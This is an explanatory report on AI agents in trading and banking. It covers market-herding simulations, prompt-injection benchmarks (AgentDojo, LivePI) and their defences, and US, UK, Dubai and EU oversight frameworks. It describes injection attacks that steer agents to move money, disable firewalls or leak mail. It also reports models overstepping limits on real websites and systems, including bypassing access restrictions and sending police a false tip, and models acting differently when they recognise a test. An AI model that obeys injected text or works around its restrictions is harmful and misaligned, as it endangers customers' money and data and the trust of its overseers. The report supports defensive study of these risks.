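Trading firms learned the value of external limits on automated trading before language models existed. In 2012, a fault at the US firm Knight Capital reactivated old program code, which sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. US rules require brokers to block orders that exceed set credit or capital limits, and EU rules require a way to cancel a trading program's orders immediately. However, a broker's credit check would not necessarily protect an agent's owner, because an order to sell 300 shares that the owner holds looks normal.

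Options make it harder to write good limits for trading agents. An option is a contract to buy or sell something at a set price, and traders often combine two so that one caps the loss on the other. In an example from Wang and Saxena, such a pair can lose at most $400, but without the protective option the loss could reach $9,900. Software that checks only the size of an order could miss this difference, so it should calculate the largest possible loss on the whole position before sending the order. This already matters because the US broker Robinhood announced in July 2026 that all its US customers could let agents trade options.

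### When a second source helps

Checking a story against a second website may not expose a false report, because both sites may have copied it from the same place. Wang and Saxena therefore want agents to count sources by where their information originated. Two newspapers that print the same news agency story would count as one source.

Recording who published a story would help, but it would not be enough. The four hoaxes came from a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a genuine press-release service, so all four would probably have passed a check on the publisher's name. An agent would also have to confirm the content, for example by looking for a regulatory filing or a statement on the company's website.

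The safeguard also has to cover most agents. When the check failed for a random half of 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs. When the fast halt and hard limits were also on, the market did not crash in any run.

An agent that waits for confirmation misses the first minutes after a true story, which may be the most profitable time to trade. In the simulation, however, selling with the crowd was costly even when the news was true. When the stock really lost 8% of its value, 400 agents without safeguards pushed the price about 10% below its new value, and their investors did worse than those who held on.

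### Would real agents crash a real market?

The simulation has only one stock and leaves out human traders, who might panic or recognise the hoax, and professional firms competing to buy cheap shares. The agent numbers apply to a thinly traded stock. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena note that this is about 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood reported in September 2026. But the comparison is less alarming because all 1,500 would have to hold the same stock and react to the same headline in the same way.

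Real agents also don't make decisions on the same schedule. When the researchers gave each agent its own interval, between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, while 600 agents crashed it in 97%. Splitting each sale into smaller orders also raised the number of agents needed for a crash. The basic result therefore seems solid within the model, but the 400-agent figure does not apply to any particular real stock.

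Mixing the three models barely helped against the headline, because all three sold on it. In the 2010-sized crash, it reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.8%. Mixing models therefore helps mainly when they respond differently.

The researchers checked whether their shortcut of copying earlier answers had caused the result. They had Luna make a fresh decision for each agent during the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and in all five runs with 400, the same as before.

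The ratings of the 15 designs are open to more doubt. The two human raters agreed on 126 of 135 ratings, but one was less familiar with how these agents work and sometimes gave lower marks as a result. ChatGPT rated five of the designs and disagreed with the final human ratings on 24 of 45 points, including foresight and reaction for all five. The audit of the published code matched the ratings of the papers on only 39 of 63 points.

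These disagreements mostly affect the choice between partial credit and none. The central finding depends less on judgement, because anyone can look for a description of a halt that bypasses the model. Commercial products may have such halts without publishing them. Wang and Saxena argue that companies under pressure to be fast probably have the same weaknesses, but they tested no commercial product, so this is a guess.

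### What regulators said in 2026

Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank of England said it was running simulations and working with other countries to find out whether trading agents would herd, meaning that they would all buy or sell together. The bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

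In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond in similar ways to the same trigger could make a stressed market more volatile. She also doubted that a person could realistically supervise every action an agent takes.

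In her speech, Breeden asked whether markets need new circuit breakers or kill switches to stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Wang and Saxena cite the speech as a public warning that agents could cause a market meltdown, which is a little stronger than what she said. In the Reuters report *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers saw a possible change of policy, because the bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

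Some of the evidence for such a decision may come from *Project Logos* (2026), which was still under way in June. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to observe language models as portfolio managers in a simulated market. Also in June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about AI agents at brokerages, including whether the agents might herd into the same trades.

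A market-wide circuit breaker stops everyone from trading, so it would have to trigger only on fairly large price movements. The fast halt in Wang and Saxena's simulation triggered on falls of well under 1%, which are far too small to justify closing an exchange. A broker could apply a halt that sensitive to its customers' agents alone and let people continue to trade, but it would first have to know which of its orders come from agents.

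## Testing agents in simulated offices and banks before release

Developers can test office and banking agents by giving them an invented mailbox or bank account, planting hostile text in the data, and checking what the agents do. Simulated markets similarly let researchers watch trading agents fail without anyone losing money.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of this kind that other researchers still use. Three of the six researchers who built it also worked at Invariant Labs, an agent security start-up. The models they tested are long out of date, but *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports tests of 13 models from six providers in AgentDojo's four settings.

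### Paying a bill in a simulated bank

AgentDojo simulates an office, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has a list of ordinary tasks and a list of attacker goals. Each security test pairs one task with one goal from the same setting, and AgentDojo includes every such pair.

| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Security tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
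| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel agency | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Bank | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The totals match the paper's headline figures of 97 tasks and 629 tests, although one caption gives the number of tools as 70 instead of 74. AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

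In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file. The agent has to open the file, find out whom to pay and how much, and make the transfer. In a security test, the data it reads also contains an instruction to send money to an attacker. Ordinary software then checks the account to see which payments the agent made. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't want a second language model to judge the result, because text that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

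They report three measures. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of security tests in which it completes the user's task without any harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share in which it does what the attacker wanted. For the bill, the possible outcomes of a security test count like this:

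| What the agent pays | Useful under attack? | Successful attack? |
|---|---|---|
| The bill only | Yes | No |
| The bill and the attacker | No | Yes |
| The attacker only | No | Yes |
| Nobody | No | No |

A low attack success rate can be misleading, because an agent that never pays anyone would score 0% but be useless. In 2024, the more capable models were easier to attack, probably because the weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

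OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the two most capable models in the study, did what the attacker wanted in 47.7% of tests when the researchers used the best version of their main attack. Choosing the most effective attack for each task raised the success rate by another 10%. The paper's introduction gives a figure of less than 25% for the best agents, which is hard to reconcile with these results and may be left over from an earlier version.

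Success rates also varied widely around the average. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack setting, where the attacker controlled much of the text that the agent read. They never succeeded when the goal was to book an expensive hotel and also email the user's personal details to the attacker. The agent often did one of the two, which counted as a failed attack even though leaking the details alone could harm a real customer.

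### LivePI: attacks through real email and chat accounts

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested agents on real services instead of simulated ones. They installed OpenClaw, an agent that can work with a user's files and accounts, on a rented server. They gave it working Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram accounts created for the test, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance. The attacker's goals included forwarding a summary of the inbox, switching off the firewall and sending cryptocurrency.

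The researchers ran 169 attacks against each of five models. The table shows the attack success rates. The last row is calculated from their results.

| Where the hostile text arrived (number of attacks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
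| Files on the server (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Public code (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public web posts (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| All except group chats (154) | 1.9% | 8.4% | 20.1% | 20.8% | 22.7% |

Every attack through a group chat succeeded, whichever model the agent used. OpenClaw's code labelled messages from anyone in the group as coming from the user, while it labelled emails and web pages as the results of tool calls. An attacker who could not message the agent privately could still give it orders in the group.

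The label may be only part of the explanation. Ye and colleagues found that such labels made little difference inside the models they studied, and a group message also sounds like something a user would write. Switching to a better model didn't help. An operator could help much more by changing the software to ignore instructions from group members other than the user. Without the group chats, Claude Opus 4.6's rate falls from 10.7% to 1.9%.

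These percentages are less precise than they look. The public-code row is based on four attacks, and the researchers give no results from repeated runs. They used GPT-5.3 to judge success, which might bias the results for or against the OpenAI model, though they also checked for actual emails, payments and changed settings. All five models have successors.

### What the system cards report

Developers publish some of their injection results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to Zhao and colleagues, the tests in the card include ART, a benchmark built from a public competition with 1.8 million submitted attacks. Most of ART is private so that developers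 can't tune their models to it, but this also means outsiders can't examine the tests behind the score.

Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company's summary of the card, reports that in coding tasks, attackers who adapted their attempts succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The attackers had 200 attempts per scenario.

A commentary on the September card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports that resistance to indirect injection improved again. It also describes a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1, which too readily accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify. This could matter a great deal in a bank, where a fraudster might claim the customer has already approved a transfer.

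### Why a 1% success rate may be too high

If each attempt at an attack has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.41% | 4% | 34% | 98% |
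| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

If an attacker tries a thousand times, keeping the chance of at least one success to 1% would require a success rate of about one in 100,000 per attempt. A test with a few hundred cases cannot measure a rate that low.

The assumption that attempts are independent is often wrong. Repeating an attack that the model reliably ignores may never work, while an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts. The average success rate over many attacks can also differ from the chance that a particular one will work. Claude Opus 4.6 followed all 15 of the group-chat attacks in LivePI and none of the 100 that arrived through files or web posts, so an attacker using group chat would have needed only one attempt.

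For a bank, the number of customers matters as much as the number of attempts. If an attacker sends one message to each of 10,000 customers and each message has a 1% chance of working, the attack will affect 100 customers on average. This average holds even if the attempts are not independent.

Attacks can also spread between agents that read each other's messages. Wang and Saxena argue that one compromised agent could start an outbreak in a channel that ten agents read, even if the agents use the model that did best in LivePI. Attacks on that model succeeded at an overall rate of 10.7%, so ten readers would mean 1.07 newly compromised agents on average, just above the one needed for the attack to keep spreading. The result depends heavily on the channel. At the 2% rate for email, the average would be 0.2 and the outbreak would soon die out. In a group chat with OpenClaw's labelling fault,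 all ten would be compromised.

### Resistance, filters and separation

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the data it reads, which costs the operator nothing extra. The gap between 1.9% and 22.7% in LivePI's last row suggests that some models resist such instructions much better than others. But the operator has to measure that resistance again whenever the developer releases a new version.

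A filter inspects text before the model reads it. In AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues used a small model trained to detect injections and stopped the agent whenever the detector flagged one. False alarms were so frequent that the agent completed considerably fewer of its ordinary tasks. Filters can also miss attacks, as Microsoft's did with EchoLeak.

Separation by design aims to limit what hostile text can do even if the model treats it as a genuine instruction. In a simple version in AgentDojo, the agent had to choose its tools before it read any outside data. An agent asked to summarise email would choose the tool for reading messages and could not send any afterwards. This lowered the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%.

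The restriction doesn't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of the tests. For example, an agent that pays a bill must be able to transfer money. The restriction also fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need.

CaMeL, a design from 2025, controls data as well as tools. Before the model reads any outside text, it turns the user's request into a plan, written as a short program in a restricted version of Python. Ordinary software then runs the program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that this software labels data by source and applies rules to each tool call based on those labels.

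For the bill, the plan might be to open the file, copy out the payee and the amount, and make one transfer. Text hidden in the file cannot add a second transfer, because the plan is already fixed. It could still supply a false account number for the planned transfer. But the software would track that the number came from the file, and a rule could make it ask the customer before paying anyone new.

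The agent completes fewer tasks with this protection. A genuine bill from a new plumber would trigger the same question, and the payment would have to wait if the customer was busy. Some requests don't fit the design at all. If a user asks the agent to do whatever an accountant's email says, the email's text has to determine the agent's actions, which CaMeL is meant to prevent.

Separation also does little to prevent false answers. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing that leads the agent to recommend that hotel. The agent takes no forbidden action, and neither did Bunq's assistant when it showed a customer a false message. The guarantee also depends on the software that implements it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that some features of Python make the plans hard to analyse and recommends a purpose-built language.

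Zhao and colleagues combined a filter in front of the model with fixed rules that allow a tool call, block it or send it to a person for approval. With GPT-5.3-Codex, none of the 169 attacks succeeded. On 123 harmless tasks, the rules blocked one of 899 tool calls and sent eight for approval, or about one interruption for every 14 tasks.

That is an excellent result with a small tradeoff, but the researchers wrote seven of the rules for the sensitive items in their own test, such as the wallet. They tested the combination with only one model and warn against treating it as general protection. The 0% also depends on people refusing the dangerous calls that the rules send to them.

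| Defence | What it promises | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trained resistance | Fewer successful attacks | New tests for every version of the model |
| Filter on incoming text | Fewer attacks reach the model | False alarms that stop ordinary tasks |
| Tools chosen in advance | No use of tools outside the chosen set | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads |
| Rules on each tool call | No action that the rules forbid | Interruptions, and rules written for each workplace |
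| CaMeL | Outside text cannot add steps to the plan | More confirmations, and some tasks it can't do |

Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that a defence can easily stop one particular attack without being robust. Defences that passed fixed tests have since failed against attackers who adapted to them. The promises in the lower half of the table hold up better against such attackers because they don't depend on recognising hostile text. For an agent that can make payments, rules on tool calls seem to be the minimum, supplemented by trained resistance and filters.

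### When a test reaches real people

Researchers deliberately make agents misbehave in these tests, so the tests need to be isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted on real websites. Models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local governments. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact".

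No attacker had planted instructions in these cases. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that the model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip claiming it might have information. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything or entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

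The police first learned of the false tip from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay "unacceptable". They found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The spam filter had prevented any harm to the investigation, but it was not part of Anthropic's test.

Other tests that year had already had more serious consequences.

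| Test | Why the model had internet access | What it affected | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner for Anthropic | A configuration error; the model's instructions said it was offline | Real systems, which models entered without permission in four incidents | Anthropic disclosed three on 30 July and found the fourth, from January, in August |
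| The UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 | The institute had allowed it | Real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs | The institute published a report on 4 August |
| Example tasks on random web pages | The task required it | A police tip website | Anthropic told the police in October |

The number of records partly explains the long delays. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 test records, which missed a set that included the January incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no further cases as serious as the four. This is reassuring, but the company ran the search itself, and one of its own models did much of the checking.

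By contrast, nobody had misconfigured the UK institute's test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that live internet access was standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests at the time but no longer is. In both kinds of cybersecurity test, the models also ran without some of the safeguards that released versions have. Testers normally do this when they want to measure what a model can do, but it makes a reliable barrier around the test more important.

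By 31 August, Anthropic had added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In October the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, asks whether Anthropic's new blocking software will work reliably. Because any classifier can miss something, disconnecting the test machine from the internet is a safer way to prevent an agent from sending a form to the police.

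A bank that tests a payment agent should use login details that don't work on its live systems, and keep the test disconnected from real payment networks. Some tests need real services. LivePI used them with accounts its researchers controlled and a wallet holding only a limited sum, which capped what a mistake could cost.

### What remains unknown about real users' data

Simulated accounts are much simpler than real ones. AgentDojo's accounts contain invented data, some of it written by language models, and each test covers one task. A real customer may give an agent many tasks over several months, with old messages and notes still in its memory. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a newer benchmark whose simulated bank includes fraud alerts and conditional transfers, but its customers are also invented. LivePI uses real email and chat accounts, but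 Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it does not replace measurements over time in different organisations.

The results also depend on which attacks the researchers chose. An attack success rate of 10% does not mean that one customer in ten will suffer an attack, because nobody knows how often criminals will try or which channels they will use. Even if all 169 attacks in LivePI failed against an agent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.8% at 95% confidence, and the real uncertainty is larger because the attacks are not a random sample.

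A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. According to Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test in 43% of its automated behaviour audits, and this affected a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. These were general audits, so the share could be quite different in a test of prompt injection. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the card gives little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the model look safer.

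Leaks of private information are especially hard to measure before release. In a simulation, software can check whether the agent has sent out any of the secrets the designers planted, but nobody has marked every sensitive sentence in a real mailbox. An agent could pass every test with a planted security code and still mention a customer's illness in a message to the customer's employer. Tests on real records would help, since detectors of personal data ranked differently on real hospital notes than on synthetic ones. But such tests would expose real people's information to an agent not yet shown to be safe.

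## The OCC framework: what bank examiners look for in an agent

After testing an agent, a bank must decide whether the results justify giving it access to customers' money and records. US bank examiners, who inspect how banks manage their risks, may later ask how the bank made that decision. Federal banking regulators gave examiners no guidance specific to agents until November 2026.

### What the April guidance left out

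Model risk is the danger that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. US regulators issued guidance on it in 2011, after banks had relied on models, most of them statistical, that badly underestimated their risks before the 2008 financial crisis.

On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The new guidance therefore covers neither a language-model agent that pays invoices nor a simple fixed-rule program that does the same job.

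The agencies planned to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including agents. In the meantime, banks remained responsible for any agents they used. According to a footnote in the guidance, quoted in Roval AI's company blog post *SR 26-2 lands* (2026), banks should rely on their own risk management for tools the guidance doesn't cover. Banks could also consult a lexicon and an AI risk framework the Treasury published in February, according to Kuehner-Hebert's *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (2026).

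CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* describes examiners asking about AI in routine examinations after April, apparently without waiting for a guide. The questions reportedly covered whether a system could reach data it wasn't authorised to use, whether the bank could shut it down, and whether suppliers and their subcontractors met the bank's own standards. CIMCON sells risk-management software and relies on other people's reporting, so this is weak evidence of how common the questions were.

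### A guide for examiners

The OCC supervises national banks, including the main banks of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citi. On 4 November it published a framework for examining how they use AI, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence", or SI, is the OCC's new name for AI, taken from a recent executive order. The term covers even a very limited invoice agent. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved it.

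The framework creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should adjust their work to the bank's size and complexity and the importance of each use of AI. They should treat AI as something that can change the risks banks already manage, such as bad loans or failures in daily operations, rather than as a separate category of risk.

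Banks will probably pay attention to the guidance anyway. Schroeder (2026) notes in the Reuters report *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. They also have a reason to prepare answers once they know what examiners may ask.

The OCC divides the subject into sixteen components, grouped under six pillars. Two components, human controls and cybersecurity, appear under more than one pillar.

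| Pillar | What an examiner would want to know | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What is the agent allowed to do? | Permitted use |
| Risk | How bad would a wrong answer or action be? | Risk classification |
| Control | What stops the agent from doing something unsafe or unauthorised? | Human controls, model risk, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who watches the agent, and who is accountable for it? | Governance, human controls, performance monitoring, reporting |
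| Resilience | Can the bank contain a failure and keep working? | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work? | Testing, records, suppliers, internal audit |

The OCC's main principle is that a bank's controls "could increase" with the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse. More serious consequences may call for less autonomy, closer human oversight and more independent checking. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal text.

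That simple agent would not have counted as a model under the April guidance. In November, the OCC started from what the software can do instead of how it works. This suits agents much better, since the same language model can be nearly harmless in one job and dangerous in another.

### The file a bank might prepare before launch

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarizes the framework's components. The framework describes nearly all of them as things a bank "may" do or consider, so they are best read as topics an examiner might ask about.

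Before launch, and again after any major change, a bank may write down the agent's permitted and prohibited uses. The document can specify who may start the agent, which data and systems it may reach, which actions it may take, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. An examiner can then compare the agent's actual permissions with this list. An assistant meant only to read loan files should not have a working connection to the payment system, even if nobody has used that connection.

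The framework includes an example method for sorting uses into risk tiers. A bank might weigh factors such as the effect on customers, the money at stake, the sensitivity of the data, the agent's autonomy and permissions, and whether the bank can reverse a mistake. Connections to other systems also matter, because an agent that only recommends which payments to approve could belong in a high tier if another program automatically carries out its recommendations.

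Under **data governance**, the bank may consider where its data comes from, how good it is, who can access it and how long the bank keeps it. This includes data the agent creates, such as logs and embeddings (numerical representations of text used for search). Attackers can sometimes turn embeddings back into text, so a bank that deletes a customer's file but keeps its embeddings may still hold recoverable information about the customer.

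**Privacy.** Topics include whether the bank may use the data for this purpose, whether it uses more data than it needs, and what the supplier may do with the data. The bank may review the answers whenever the model, supplier, data or purpose changes, so a routine switch to a newer model could reopen the privacy review.

**Cybersecurity.** The bank may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, which is an argument for least privilege.

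How much and how often the bank tests, and how independent the testers are, may depend on how important the use is. The framework sets no required pass mark, so the bank has to justify its own, which is hard when even a 1% attack success rate could affect many customers. The OCC's coverage of monitoring after launch includes both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

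A bank may keep an inventory of each agent's permitted use, owner, origin, degree of autonomy and monitoring plans. Internal reports may cover major changes, incidents, exceptions to the controls and compensation for customers. A useful record would also show which document or payment description influenced an agent's action. Without this information, investigators may see that a payment was correctly authorised but not know why the agent made it.

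### Approval or supervision

Under "human-in-the-loop" control, a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. Under "human-on-the-loop" control, the agent acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Morrison Foerster reports that that person needs the authority and the practical ability to intervene. The choice between the two may depend on the consequences, the agent's autonomy, how many actions it takes and whether the bank can undo them.

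Suppose a payment agent handles 2,000 invoices in an eight-hour day. If a person takes 30 seconds to check each payment, approving all of them takes almost 17 hours, slightly more than a full day's work for two people. The bank could instead require approval only for new payees and payments above $5,000. If these make up 3% of payments, checking them takes half an hour.

The agent makes the other 1,940 payments under supervision, at about four a minute. A supervisor who notices a fault may be too late to stop the payment that revealed it. The most the bank could send out wrongly before the agent stops is roughly:

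payments per minute × minutes until the agent stops × largest payment allowed without approval

If stopping the agent takes five minutes, this is 4 × 5 × $5,000, or $100,000. Lowering the limit to $1,000 reduces it to $20,000 but sends more payments to a person for approval. The calculation assumes that somebody notices the fault at once. If the false payments look normal, the agent could continue all day, so the bank would also need a hard limit on the daily total.

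Human supervision is a weak safeguard for fast actions that the bank cannot reverse, unless software limits the damage until a person can intervene. Approval works only while reviewers keep reading what they approve, so an examiner could ask how often they reject anything. If reviewers approved every false invoice the bank planted in a test, their approval is a weak control.

### Two agents, two sets of evidence

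Suppose the same bank also wants to launch a document assistant. The assistant searches loan files to answer employees' questions and drafts customer letters for employees to read and send. The OCC did not publish a pair of cases like this, but applying its criteria could produce something like the following.

| Topic | Document assistant | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Which files it can search, and proof that it cannot send letters | Which accounts, payees and amounts it can use, and proof that it cannot change its own limits |
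| Worst likely harm | A customer's private details reach the wrong person | Money goes to a criminal |
| Can the bank undo it? | No, once someone outside has a copy | Sometimes, if it acts quickly |
| Human control | An employee checks each letter before sending it | A person approves risky payments and supervises the rest |
| Data and privacy | Results of permission checks, and the share of personal data that redaction misses | A list of fields that outsiders can write to, and rules for keeping payment descriptions |
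| Security tests | Attempts to obtain another customer's file, and hostile text in documents | Hostile invoices, changed account numbers, repeated requests and attempts to exceed the limits |
| Recovery | Staff search the files themselves | Staff find out which payments went through, then complete the rest without the agent |
| Records | The question, the files retrieved, the draft and the person who sent it | The invoice, the source of the account number, the checks, any approval and the receipt |

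The payment agent needs more evidence about what happens when the model fails. For example, a bank might show that the payment software rejects an excessive transfer even when testers bypass the model and send the request directly. If the bank later changed the model but not the payment software, that result would still be useful, but the bank would need to repeat any test of how well the model resists hostile invoices.

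The document assistant does not necessarily belong in a lower tier. In the OCC's example, the safer model is limited to internal drafting, but this assistant reads sensitive files and writes to customers. If it also reads customers' emails, it has the combination of outside text and private data that made EchoLeak possible. An employee who checks each letter may catch a wrong interest rate but miss a detail from someone else's file. The bank might sensibly put both agents in a high tier and require different evidence for each.

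### When the agent belongs to the customer

A bank cannot inspect the instructions of a customer's agent or choose its model. The OCC published its framework less than two weeks after reports that banks had found such agents inside customers' accounts. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework covers outside agents under operational resilience. For more serious or autonomous uses, a bank may plan and test how it would detect and contain a failure, suspend the system and recover. These plans may include outside agents that use the bank's channels.

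This gives examiners a reason to ask whether a bank can recognise a customer's agent and stop it without locking out the customer. It doesn't settle whether the bank must admit the agent, or who pays if the agent makes a mistake.

### What state examiners and Dubai's regulator add

State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published their own guide seven weeks before the OCC did. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the agencies' umbrella group set out questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) says the guide gives banks a clearer view of how examiners may assess AI, including generative AI. A list of documents is especially useful to a small bank, which may have nobody working mainly on AI risk.

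*Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) is a discussion paper that Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, wrote with the research initiative Cambridge Digital Innovation and Regulation. It creates no requirements. The paper examines what it means to give an agent authority and focuses on the whole system in use, meaning what the agent can access, what authority it has and which important operations it can affect.

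The paper's most useful distinction is between permitted actions and intended outcomes. Suppose a payment agent is allowed to pay approved suppliers up to $5,000, and it pays a $3,000 invoice twice because the first confirmation got lost. Each payment is permitted, but the bank intended only one. A list of allowed actions would not reveal the problem, so the bank would also need to check that each invoice is paid exactly once.

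The paper also separates restoring a service from "trusted recovery", which means being confident that the restored identities, systems, data and transaction records are correct. If a bank shuts down a payment agent halfway through a batch, it has to establish which payments went out and whether the agent's own record of them is accurate before restarting it. Otherwise the agent could send some of them again.

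### The customer's side: data protection impact assessments

Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a bank in the EU must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before its agent processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. New technology makes a high risk more likely. The law specifically requires an assessment for large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records, and for extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects.

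At a minimum, the assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, evaluate whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out the measures planned to address those risks. If the organisation has a data protection officer, it must ask for that person's advice. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of the people affected or their representatives.

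The OCC's privacy topics overlap with these, and its risk factors include harm to customers. But the OCC's framework is mainly about whether the bank is controlling its risks, while Article 35 is about the risk to each person. If a document assistant reveals a customer's illness to their employer, the customer could lose their job, even though the harm to the bank may be trivial.

Asking whether an assistant needs the data can also change its design. Payment records can reveal a person's religion, union membership or medical treatment. A bank might show its examiner that a spending assistant stores these records securely and leaks nothing in tests, but under Article 35 it would also have to explain why the assistant needs to read every payment description when a customer asks only for a balance. It would also have to consider the people who sent those payments, even if they are not the bank's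 customers and have never heard of the assistant.

Article 35 is also binding. If the assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the planned measures, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. Failing to carry out a required assessment can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A completed assessment does not prove that the agent is secure, because the organisation writes it and may misjudge how easily an attacker could hijack the agent.

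### Whether banks need a firmer standard

The April exclusion drew criticism before the OCC had published anything to fill the gap. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece, accepts that the old guidance fitted language models badly but objects that regulators removed one framework for governing them without supplying another. Examiners could still ask a bank how it tests and monitors its agents, but the bank would have no agreed standard to meet.

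The November framework fixes only part of this. Banks can now see the topics, but the OCC has not told them how much testing is enough or which actions always need a person's approval. Two banks could set very different limits for similar payment agents, and each could argue that its controls match the risk. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to act, and contrasts their position with the federal agencies' decision to leave agents out of their guidance.

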